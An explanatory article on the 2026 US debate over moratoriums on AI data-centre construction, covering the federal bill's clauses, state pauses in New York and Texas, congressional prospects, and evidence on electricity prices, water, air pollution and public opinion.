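# Halting AI data-centre construction or governing what exists: the moratorium debate and the gun-control analogy

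## Data centres, chips and models: what the dispute is about

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of neighbouring buildings, full of servers whose specialised chips train or run artificial-intelligence models. In 2026, whether to keep building them became a political question in the United States. Some people want a moratorium, a legal halt to new construction or permits that lasts for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Others reply that AI already exists, that nobody can un-invent it, and that governments should regulate its use instead, as people often argue about guns. Much of the dispute depends on what "already exists" covers, and judging that requires some understanding of how the technology works.

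### Inside an AI data centre

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Chips exchange data faster when they sit close together, so engineers pack them into metal cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres high, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside then release it into the air. Most sites also have diesel generators for backup, and some have their own gas turbines because the local grid cannot yet supply them.

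These machines do two jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a vast body of text and adjusting a very large set of numbers until they capture its patterns. The finished file of numbers is the model's weights, and anyone who holds it can copy it like any other file. Inference is running the finished model for users. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and a single chatbot reply at around 100 trillion. One training run therefore takes as much calculation as a trillion replies. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, so inference would match that total once each user had received about a thousand replies.

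Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running models. The same data centre can be used for both, often at the same time, and outsiders frequently do not know which company is using it. A law that stops construction therefore cannot easily prevent the training of future models without also limiting the supply of current ones.

### Why people count in megawatts

The size of an AI data centre is usually measured by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Companies seldom publish how many chips they own, but electricity is easier to observe because a large site needs permits, a grid connection or power plant, and rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite photographs. Electricity is also often scarce enough to determine where a company can build.

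The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the bill at the centre of the national debate, sets one of its thresholds at 20 MW, enough to power about 20,000 American homes or fewer than 200 of the Nvidia racks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest running in November 2026. Its capacity was about 1,037 MW, compared with the average of about 800 MW drawn by the city of San Diego. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

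The bill's 20 MW threshold refers to the load of a whole site, whereas Epoch AI's ranking counts only the computing hardware. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance for Amazon's cooling and other overheads brings New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW, about sixty times the threshold. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Five things people mean by "existing AI"

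Economists distinguish a stock, the quantity of something that exists now, from a flow, the quantity made or built each year. A moratorium limits the flow, while a shutdown, which means switching off or confiscating data centres or chips that already operate, reduces the stock. When legislators ban something, they often exempt what people already own, which lawyers call grandfathering. The distinction between stock and flow is harder to apply to AI than to guns or houses, because "existing AI" covers at least five things, each with its own stock and flow.

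Data centres are the most visible part of the dispute. World capacity for data centres of every kind stands at 120 GW, nearly 80% of it in China, the European Union and the United States, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Another 120 GW could follow by 2030, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. The agency also tracks 93 large sites designed specifically for AI. These had reached 17 GW by September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when complete. Since roughly two thirds of their capacity is still to come, anyone drafting a moratorium has to decide whether a half-finished campus counts as existing capacity or new construction. A ban in one place could also merely move construction to another town, state or country.

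Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads, well above the 17 GW at the IEA's 93 sites. The two estimates use different methods, but the gap suggests that a large share of the world's AI chips sits in older or smaller buildings that attract less attention. Owners can also sell chips, ship them, or replace them with faster ones in the same building, so the stock of compute can grow without new construction.

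A third meaning is the models that companies run on their own servers, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A user sends a question to the data centre and receives an answer but never holds a copy of the model, so the company can change, restrict or withdraw it. The flow here is new models and new versions, which companies can keep producing with the compute they already have.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and nobody keeps a register of them. Running one still takes chips, though an ordinary computer may be enough for a small model. The claim that AI cannot be "put back" is most literally true of these models. Recall (taking a technology out of use after it has spread) is therefore a very different task for published weights than for a data centre.

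The last of these is know-how, which includes published research, code and engineers' experience. As it grows, developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Ostrovsky notes that better software and hardware are rapidly making it cheaper to train and run a model at any fixed level of ability. Know-how would presumably keep growing during a building freeze. Some critics of pauses fear a compute overhang, in which unused chips or better methods accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

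A building moratorium directly affects the supply of new data centres and, in part, the supply of new chips. It affects models and know-how only by limiting the compute available for them. People who say that AI is already here seem mostly to mean models and know-how, while people who want to stop it are talking about data-centre construction, so both can be right.

### The scale of the build-out in 2026

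New data-centre investment is very large compared with the existing stock. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and puts their combined full-year guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion. In January, their guidance was about $640 billion. These company-wide totals include some spending on things other than data centres. The IEA puts worldwide investment in data centres alone at $565 billion in 2025, with a further $4 trillion of associated investment by 2030, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

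Computing capacity grows faster than spending or floor space because each generation of chips does more with the same power. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that rate held, a one-year halt would cover about 1.7 doublings, which is why both advocates and opponents treat even short pauses as consequential.

Electricity use is rising too, though from a modest base. Data centres of all kinds consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 by 2030, about 3% of world demand. The agency's November outlook rounds the 2030 figure up to 1,000. Data centres' consumption grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. (Using 485 terawatt-hours in a year means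 drawing about 55 GW on average. This is less than half of the 120 GW above because capacity is the most a site can draw, few sites run at full capacity, and companies have added capacity since.) In the United States, Ostrovsky estimates that AI accounts for only a few per cent of annual electricity consumption, well below air conditioning at 12%. The strain is concentrated in places such as Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, where planned data-centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand that the grid can now support.

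Much of what companies have announced will therefore be late even without a moratorium. The IEA points to shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging, transformers and gas turbines, and to waits of several years for grid connections. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late. Developers have responded by planning their own power plants. As of August 2026, they had plans for about 180 GW of gas-fired generation tied to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's total gas capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Any estimate of what a moratorium would prevent has to start from this slower pace of construction rather than from the companies' announcements.

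### From a training pause to a building freeze

The best-known early demand for a halt concerned training, not construction. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. No pause followed, and six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were caught in a "race to the bottom".

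Opposition to data centres developed separately, out of worries about electricity bills, water and pollution. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, calls anger over power prices a key factor in Democratic election wins in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. In October of that year, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide moratorium. Its policy director recalls in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that the call was mostly dismissed. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, endorsed the idea on 16 December, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025) in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*.

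Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March 2026. By then more than 100 communities had enacted their own moratoriums, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026); the Inquirer reported more cautiously that dozens of cities and counties were considering them. Few people expected the bill to pass. It combined the complaints about AI and about its buildings, and it changed what would be halted. The 2023 letter would have stopped new models and let construction continue, whereas the 2026 bill would stop construction and let companies train new models in their existing data centres. Neither would switch off anything already running.

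### The two positions

The strongest case for a halt is that rules should come before construction. Sanders said in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that Congress "has done virtually nothing" to control AI, and he presents the moratorium as a way to give it time to act. Data centres are the part of AI that a government can most easily see and refuse, and refusing one costs far less before a company has spent tens of billions of dollars than after. Supporters also don't think the companies can be relied on to stop by themselves. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both said they would favour slowing down if others did too, and a law that binds every company at once would partly meet that condition, at least within one country.

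Those who would rather govern what exists argue that a freeze on American construction would leave every existing model, downloaded copy and trained engineer in place. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says a freeze "risks rationing access to digital services", and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, says it would help hand the lead in AI to China. This camp wants lawmakers to address the harms directly. Lawmakers could make data centres pay for their own power, set rules for what companies release, and consider repurposing, which means turning existing centres, chips or models to uses other than those their owners chose. Members of the camp differ widely on how much regulation they want, and the White House's framework of March 2026 pairs limited federal rules with a bar on state ones. State legislatures, however, had already enacted 47 data-centre measures in their 2026 sessions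 by the end of July. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts 16 that impose new regulations and nine that cut back existing incentives.

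## What the proposed halts would stop

The measures of 2026 stop different things, although reporters use "moratorium", "pause", "freeze" and "ban" almost interchangeably for them. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop work even on data centres already under construction. New York's pause covers only large new sites. The Texas measure withholds a connection to the grid, so a developer there could in principle keep building. The effect of a halt depends on which stage of a project it blocks, how long it lasts and who can end it.

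### Four kinds of halt

Before a data centre can run, its developer needs suitably zoned land, an approved site plan, environmental permits, water, sewerage and power. A government can interrupt a project by blocking any one of these.

A construction moratorium forbids the building work itself. A developer who already holds every permit still has to stop, unless the law exempts projects under way. The halt ends on a fixed date or when stated conditions are met.

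Under a permit pause, officials stop issuing one or more of the approvals a project needs. Developers who already have those approvals carry on, so a pause probably has little effect on what opens next year and more on what opens several years later. According to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), some local pauses suspend zoning, plan approval or siting decisions, others suspend water or septic service, and a few suspend electrical service. Most give the local government time to decide how to regulate such projects.

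A freeze on grid connections stops the grid operator from approving new hook-ups, but doesn't restrict the building or its permits. A developer can still power the site with its own gas turbines if the state will license them.

Legal 500 considers a permanent local ban on data centres almost certain to fail in court as an illegal exclusion of a lawful use of land, which is why towns and their lawyers have turned to moratoriums. Temporary halts can also be challenged in court if the body that adopts them lacks the power to do so. Hill County in Texas repealed its one-year construction moratorium after a company with rights to buy 800 acres sued, as K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) recounts.

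Proposals to shut down or confine existing chips are a separate matter.

### The federal bill, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate bill opens with findings that quote technology executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance and human extinction. Only one finding is about the demands of a data centre itself. It concerns Meta's site in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. But the rest of the bill deals mainly with buildings and hardware.

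Section 3(a) defines an AI data centre as all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. This wording makes it hard for a company to split a campus into several small ones on paper. The site must then meet one of two tests:

- Someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its power demand.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack.

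The 20-kilowatt threshold separates ordinary racks from the much denser AI ones. News summaries tend to mention only the 20 MW figure, which is misleading because the bill covers small AI sites and excludes large conventional data centres with ordinary air-cooled racks, unless they also run AI at scale. The bill does not define "at scale" or "artificial intelligence models", and it does not assign an agency to define them.

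Under section 3(b) of the bill, the construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centres "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" would have the most immediate effect, because it covers sites already under construction, which the bill does not exempt. An unfinished campus could keep running its completed halls but would have to stop work on the rest.

The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that "ensure" a list of outcomes:

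- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Data centres built or upgraded afterwards do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidy and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

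One of those laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium, so meeting the conditions would not be enough. The conditions are very demanding if "ensure" is read literally, since no statute can guarantee that AI will displace nobody. But no Congress can bind a later one, and a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. That makes them closer to a bargaining position than a binding requirement. The bill's more durable effect would be to change the default from letting construction continue while Congress argues to keeping it stopped until both chambers and the president agree to end the moratorium, or two thirds of each chamber override his veto.

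Section 3(c) also applies to sites already running. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its financing, water and energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and jobs. Each report must include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing sites presumably could not provide one. Texas, for example, exempts qualifying data-centre equipment from its 6.25% sales tax (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). The bill does not specify what happens if a site cannot certify. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or other penalty for building in violation of the halt. The government would probably have to ask a court for an injunction.

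Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to block exports of chips, and of almost anything containing them, for use in AI data centres or in training or running AI models at scale. The ban would cover every country without laws "comparable" to those on the list above. The United States has no such laws itself, and it is doubtful that any other country meets the whole list, so at first the ban would probably apply almost everywhere. It would continue after the domestic moratorium ended. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presents the clause as a way to stop a global race. The ban would at least make it harder for an American company to respond to the moratorium by shipping its chips to a new site abroad, though it would not affect chips that China designs and makes for itself.

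Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, all Democrats. Her office's summary, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes the same conditions, reports and export ban in slightly different terms. It refers to threats to "long-term economic and social stability" rather than to "the future of humanity", the phrase used in the March announcement. It also describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing data centres, while the Senate text forbids "upgrading" them, which could be an important difference.

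### Three test cases

Suppose a company plans a 12 MW site for training AI models. The site is well below 20 MW, so the bill would cover it only if it met the "at scale" test. At more than 100 kilowatts a rack, 12 MW could power at most about 8,600 chips. A court would probably regard training on thousands of chips as development at scale, and the site would then have to wait. The company could argue that the test covers only sites that "are used" for AI, which an unbuilt site is not. The wording leaves room for this argument, but it seems weak because section 3(b) expressly mentions new data centres.

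The bill would stop a weather service from building a 25 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer to simulate the atmosphere from the equations of physics, even though the machine would run no AI models. The 20 MW test depends on power and equipment, not purpose, and the bill has no exemption for public or scientific machines. Even a university that draws more than 20 MW across its campus and owns one liquid-cooled rack seems to fit the wording, though a court might hesitate to call the whole campus a data centre.

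The hardest case is an existing AI hall whose chips are wearing out. Swapping a failed chip for an identical one looks like maintenance. But an owner who refits a whole hall after several years will usually install faster chips. That is arguably an upgrade even if the walls and power supply stay the same, because the definition counts equipment and server racks as part of the data centre. If courts agreed, owners could no longer add compute by refitting old buildings, and American capacity might slowly shrink as identical spares ran out. The moratorium would then restrict existing compute as well as additions to it. The same refit might be lawful under the House text if that text follows its summary, because a hall that keeps its size and power limit has not obviously expanded.

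Congress could fix all three problems by amending the bill to define "at scale", exempt non-AI computing and set a rule on replacement parts. Until it does, estimates of what the bill would stop will vary with how people interpret it.

### New York's pause and Maine's veto

State measures are narrower. New York's legislature acted first, on 4 June. Its bill would have frozen permits for larger data centres for 12 months (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul had not taken a position at the time (Hallum, 2026, *New York State Lawmakers Pass One-Year Data Center Construction Moratorium*).

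On 14 July, Hochul issued an executive order. It bars new data centres of 50 MW or more for a year while regulators write standards on energy, water and environmental effects, according to Coen's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). When she announced the order, Hochul promised to lift the pause once the standards were final, so it could end sooner. The Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) describes it as lasting "up to a year".

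New York's own regulators can satisfy the order's conditions by finishing their standards, without another vote, whereas the federal bill's halt would depend on Congress. The standards apply to the buildings, not to AI products. *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, from the governor's office, lists what regulators are to consider, including a fund through which data centres would pay for grid improvements, an insurance pool against speculative projects, and a requirement that data centres finance new clean power for their own use. Hochul separately wants the legislature to repeal sales-tax exemptions for very large sites.

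Size alone determines which sites the order covers. A 45 MW AI training site could go ahead in New York, although the federal bill would stop it. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that some state lawmakers think the order is too weak, and that by early December a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul. Signing a statute would bind her more than the order does, since a governor can withdraw an executive order without the legislature.

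Maine's legislature passed a moratorium bill, LD 307, in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The veto evidently held, because Coen describes New York's July measure as the country's first statewide moratorium.

### The Texas freeze on grid connections

Texas instead held up data centres' connections to the power grid. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection from ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves most of the state. No project in the queue could move forward until the audit was complete, and ERCOT would have to refuse any that failed to comply (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that ERCOT promptly suspended the notices it had planned to send to large projects on 7 August.

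Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts the queue at 474 GW of requests, about 90% of them from data centres. That is more than three times the capacity of all the world's data centres today, so developers cannot have meant to build most of it soon, and much of it is probably speculative or duplicate. Figures for what the freeze "stopped" therefore need care. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the consultancy Modo Energy's count of about 25 GW under construction in Texas, another 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW that developers have only announced or begun to study.

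Developers can also avoid a grid freeze by using their own generators. Abbott partly closed this loophole by temporarily banning air permits for data-centre projects, but he never issued a formal moratorium, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*. The audit was due to finish at the end of 2026. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the pause lacked a clear timeline and enforcement rules and missed most mid-size projects.

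Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on 19 January. She has promised to ban all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. An investor quoted by Zeitlin cites an interview in which she said the ban would affect new permits, not projects that already have them. The ban would then delay the 90 GW at an early stage and let nearly 30 GW proceed. The federal bill would also stop the 25 GW under construction.

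The Texas legislative session runs until May, and Republicans still control the state senate. If the two chambers cannot agree on protections, a pause that depends on those protections could last well beyond the spring. John Hall of the Houston Advanced Research Center, an environmental policy group, told Texas Public Radio that extending the pause is largely within Governor Abbott's authority.

The three test cases, with a half-built site added, come out differently under each measure:

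| Project | Federal bill (Senate text) | New York order | Texas directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 12 MW AI training site | Probably stopped | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| New 25 MW weather supercomputer, liquid-cooled | Stopped | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Existing hall that installs faster chips on the same power supply | Probably stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Half-built 200 MW site awaiting a grid connection | Stopped | Depends on whether it counts as new | Building can continue, but the connection waits |

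More states may follow. The governors-elect of Georgia and Ohio have both called for pauses, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary posted on a trading blog. It cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of nine states whose governors have imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41% of the American total, though developers would not have built all of it.

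### Prospects in the new Congress

The federal bill did not advance in 2026. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a moratorium was not under consideration when the House energy committee prepared to vote on data-centre legislation in July. The House instead passed, by a wide margin, a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the electricity they use, although they would not have to adopt such charges, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

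Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The same election included 41 ballot measures on data centres across ten states, according to Edwards's *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (2026). Two weeks later, several House Democrats and members-elect gathered outside the Capitol to call for the moratorium. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). By then the House version had 20 co-sponsors, according to Heffernan. One Republican senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, has also called for a moratorium, though that does not necessarily mean he endorses this bill (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026).

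Passage still looks unlikely. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so the sponsors must reintroduce theirs. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) from American Journal News, a partisan outlet. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and at least one Democrat, John Fetterman, opposes a freeze. President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members voted. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector* reports that Ed Mills, an analyst at Raymond James, thinks some AI legislation is more likely than people expect, partly because Democrats could attach it to must-pass budget or defence bills. That route suits a rule on testing or electricity costs better than a nationwide halt to construction.

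The leadership's plans are similar. IBTimes UK reports that Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, wants to protect consumers from higher energy costs, and that Representative Lori Trahan is preparing bills on independent model testing and corporate liability. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat on the House energy committee, plans a single bill on electricity costs, water, secrecy agreements and the return of leased farmland. The planned bill does not include a halt. His existing rate bill would make utilities charge data centres above 50 MW for the power and equipment needed to serve them. If these bills passed, Congress would meet parts of Sanders's list without stopping construction.

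Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a separate bill that deals with AI models directly. Heffernan says it would forbid further training or modification of any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department issued safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A recent leading training run used about ten times that many operations. The bill would therefore stop work that the data-centre moratorium would allow. It had received no hearing by early November.

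### Federal power over state limits

Congress could also do the opposite and override the states. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and the White House asked for limits on state AI rules in its March framework. So far the administration has mostly relied on pressure and federal land. A day after Hochul announced New York's pause, Trump demanded that the state reverse it, and she refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). In a July 2025 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to speed up their own permit reviews, but this does not replace a missing state permit. In November a Commerce Department adviser described possible data-centre guidance that states would be free to ignore.

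Saxena reports that an AT&T executive at the same event argued for federal permitting rules that would override conflicting state requirements. The executive also praised a bipartisan permitting bill that cleared a Senate procedural vote on 9 November and would make data centres pay for the transmission upgrades they need. A national permit timetable might considerably weaken a state pause, depending on whether the bill's final text covered state approvals.

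The administration has promoted data centres on federal land partly to get round state and local opposition, according to American Journal News. On 11 November Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced H.R. 11002, which would require approval from Congress before anyone developed, sold or transferred land run by the Forest Service or the Interior Department for a data centre. TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands* notes that developers are already pursuing sites on other federal property, including Energy Department land in Kentucky and Ohio and Army land in Texas and Utah. Dexter's bill would not cover those sites, but the Sanders bill would, because its halt has no exemption for federal land.

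## The argument from local costs and public consent

Most local limits on data centres, and part of the case for the federal bill, rest on an argument that has little to do with what AI can do. It would work equally well against an aluminium smelter that needed as much power. Its steps are:

1. Data centres impose costs on people who did not agree to them.
2. Present rules do not make the builders pay those costs.
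3. Once a company has built a data centre, a community cannot practically undo it.
4. So construction should wait until better rules are in force.

The dispute here is mostly about electricity bills and who gets to decide. The fear that AI itself could cause a catastrophe supports a separate argument for a halt.

### Capacity prices in the PJM region

Campaigners most often cite evidence from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every winning plant receives the same price, so if forecast demand rises faster than supply, PJM pays more for every megawatt it buys, not just the extra ones. Customers cover the cost through their bills.

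That price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. It has since stayed between $325 and $334 only because of temporary caps, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Joseph Bowring, whose firm is PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38%. He puts their share over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion.

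These totals overstate what households will pay. PJM (2026) pointed out when it announced the July result that utilities that own power plants or buy under long-term contracts do not pay the auction price on that part of their supply. Businesses, including the data centres themselves, also bear some of the cost. The monitor presumably took the supply of power plants as given in its calculation, although New Jersey's investigators think it is short partly because investors are waiting to see how PJM will reform the market.

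Very little of the increase comes from data centres that already run. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites not yet built. Customers are paying for expected construction, which a moratorium would stop. But PJM has already set its main auction prices up to the middle of 2029, so a halt imposed now would do little to lower bills before then.

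### Evidence that new load can lower rates

The best opposing evidence comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. The study estimates that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered its residential electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024.

More demand can make electricity cheaper by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and plants and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents for lines and plants plus perhaps 5 cents for fuel, or 15 cents in total. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents each, and even if fuel rises to 6 cents, the price drops to 14. But if the utility has to spend an extra $50 million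 a year on new lines and plants to supply the data centre, the fixed cost is 12 cents and the price rises to 18. Whether data centres raise bills therefore depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has and what it costs to add more.

A simple comparison of states can't show whether data centres raise electricity prices, because developers look for cheap power, and that alone would make data centres appear to lower prices. Watten and his co-authors instead use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres were built. Fibre-optic cables later followed the highways and data centres followed the cables, for reasons unconnected with today's electricity prices. The method fails if highway mileage affects prices in some other way. The researchers control for population and economic activity, but a state's size and geography could still matter.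 They find no sign that costs shifted from data centres to households.

They also calculate that data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 cut average residential prices by about 6%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by about 160%, but compounding the 3.5% over that growth gives a cut nearer 5%.

The study does not contradict the PJM figures, since its data end in 2024 and PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The study cautions that its result may not hold for AI sites, which are much larger, or where shortages of turbines and transformers make new supply expensive. It also notes that if forecast demand never arrives, the remaining customers must pay for the equipment built to meet it.

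Other research mostly fits this division. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, reports that average American electricity prices kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose faster than inflation in 2025, for reasons that varied by region. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that links growing demand with smaller price rises everywhere except in PJM. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county's first data centre arrived, so the national average may hide some local increases.

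Evidence on future costs comes only from models. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated 371 announced projects in Texas, which would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, residential electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 more a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That is probably somewhat high as a forecast, because only about 30 GW in Texas is under construction or has permits.

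The claim that data centres have already raised bills across the country is therefore weak, but there is a much stronger case that they are raising bills in PJM and could do so wherever demand grows faster than supply.

### Water and air

Water is a local problem more than a national one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that golf courses together use far more water than data centres do. That is a fair reply to claims of a national water crisis, but it doesn't help a town whose own supply is short, and Cato accepts that the question is legitimate in some regions. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that voters in one Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on users of more than 100,000 gallons a day, which only another public vote can reverse. That limit is about what 330 American households use.

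Air pollution comes from backup diesel generators and, increasingly, from gas turbines that supply a site full time. It will probably affect many more places as more developers build their own gas-fired plants. The best-known dispute is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight. Mother Jones traces much of the national opposition to that campaign and reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of color. People who live beside turbines breathe this pollution whatever happens to their electricity rates.

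### The votes of 2026

It is easier to judge now than a year ago whether people have agreed to these costs. On 3 November, voters chose restriction in 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres. Redbud Consulting, a firm that tracks ballots, counted 45 measures, with the same single exception.

Few of these were outright bans, despite The New Republic's headline. Its article identifies at least six places that specifically banned construction. According to National Law Review (2026), the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW. Other communities required voter approval for large projects, or paused development for, say, 180 days while officials wrote rules. But a 25 MW cap allows an ordinary data centre and excludes any large AI campus, so it works much like a ban on the projects in dispute. Critics have questioned whether such thresholds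 have any clear technical basis.

Mother Jones reports that 77% of voters across the ballot measures opposed data centres, and that citizens rather than officials had put more than half of the measures on the ballot. These voters are not a representative sample of the country, because opponents had to be organised already to get a measure on the ballot, and the great majority of the measures were in Ohio.

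National polls point the same way, however:

- A Gallup poll released in May found about 70% of Americans opposed to data centres near them, a figure that Watten and colleagues cite.
- Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found 75% opposed in August.
- Quinnipiac University found in September that 72% of voters would oppose one in their community, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

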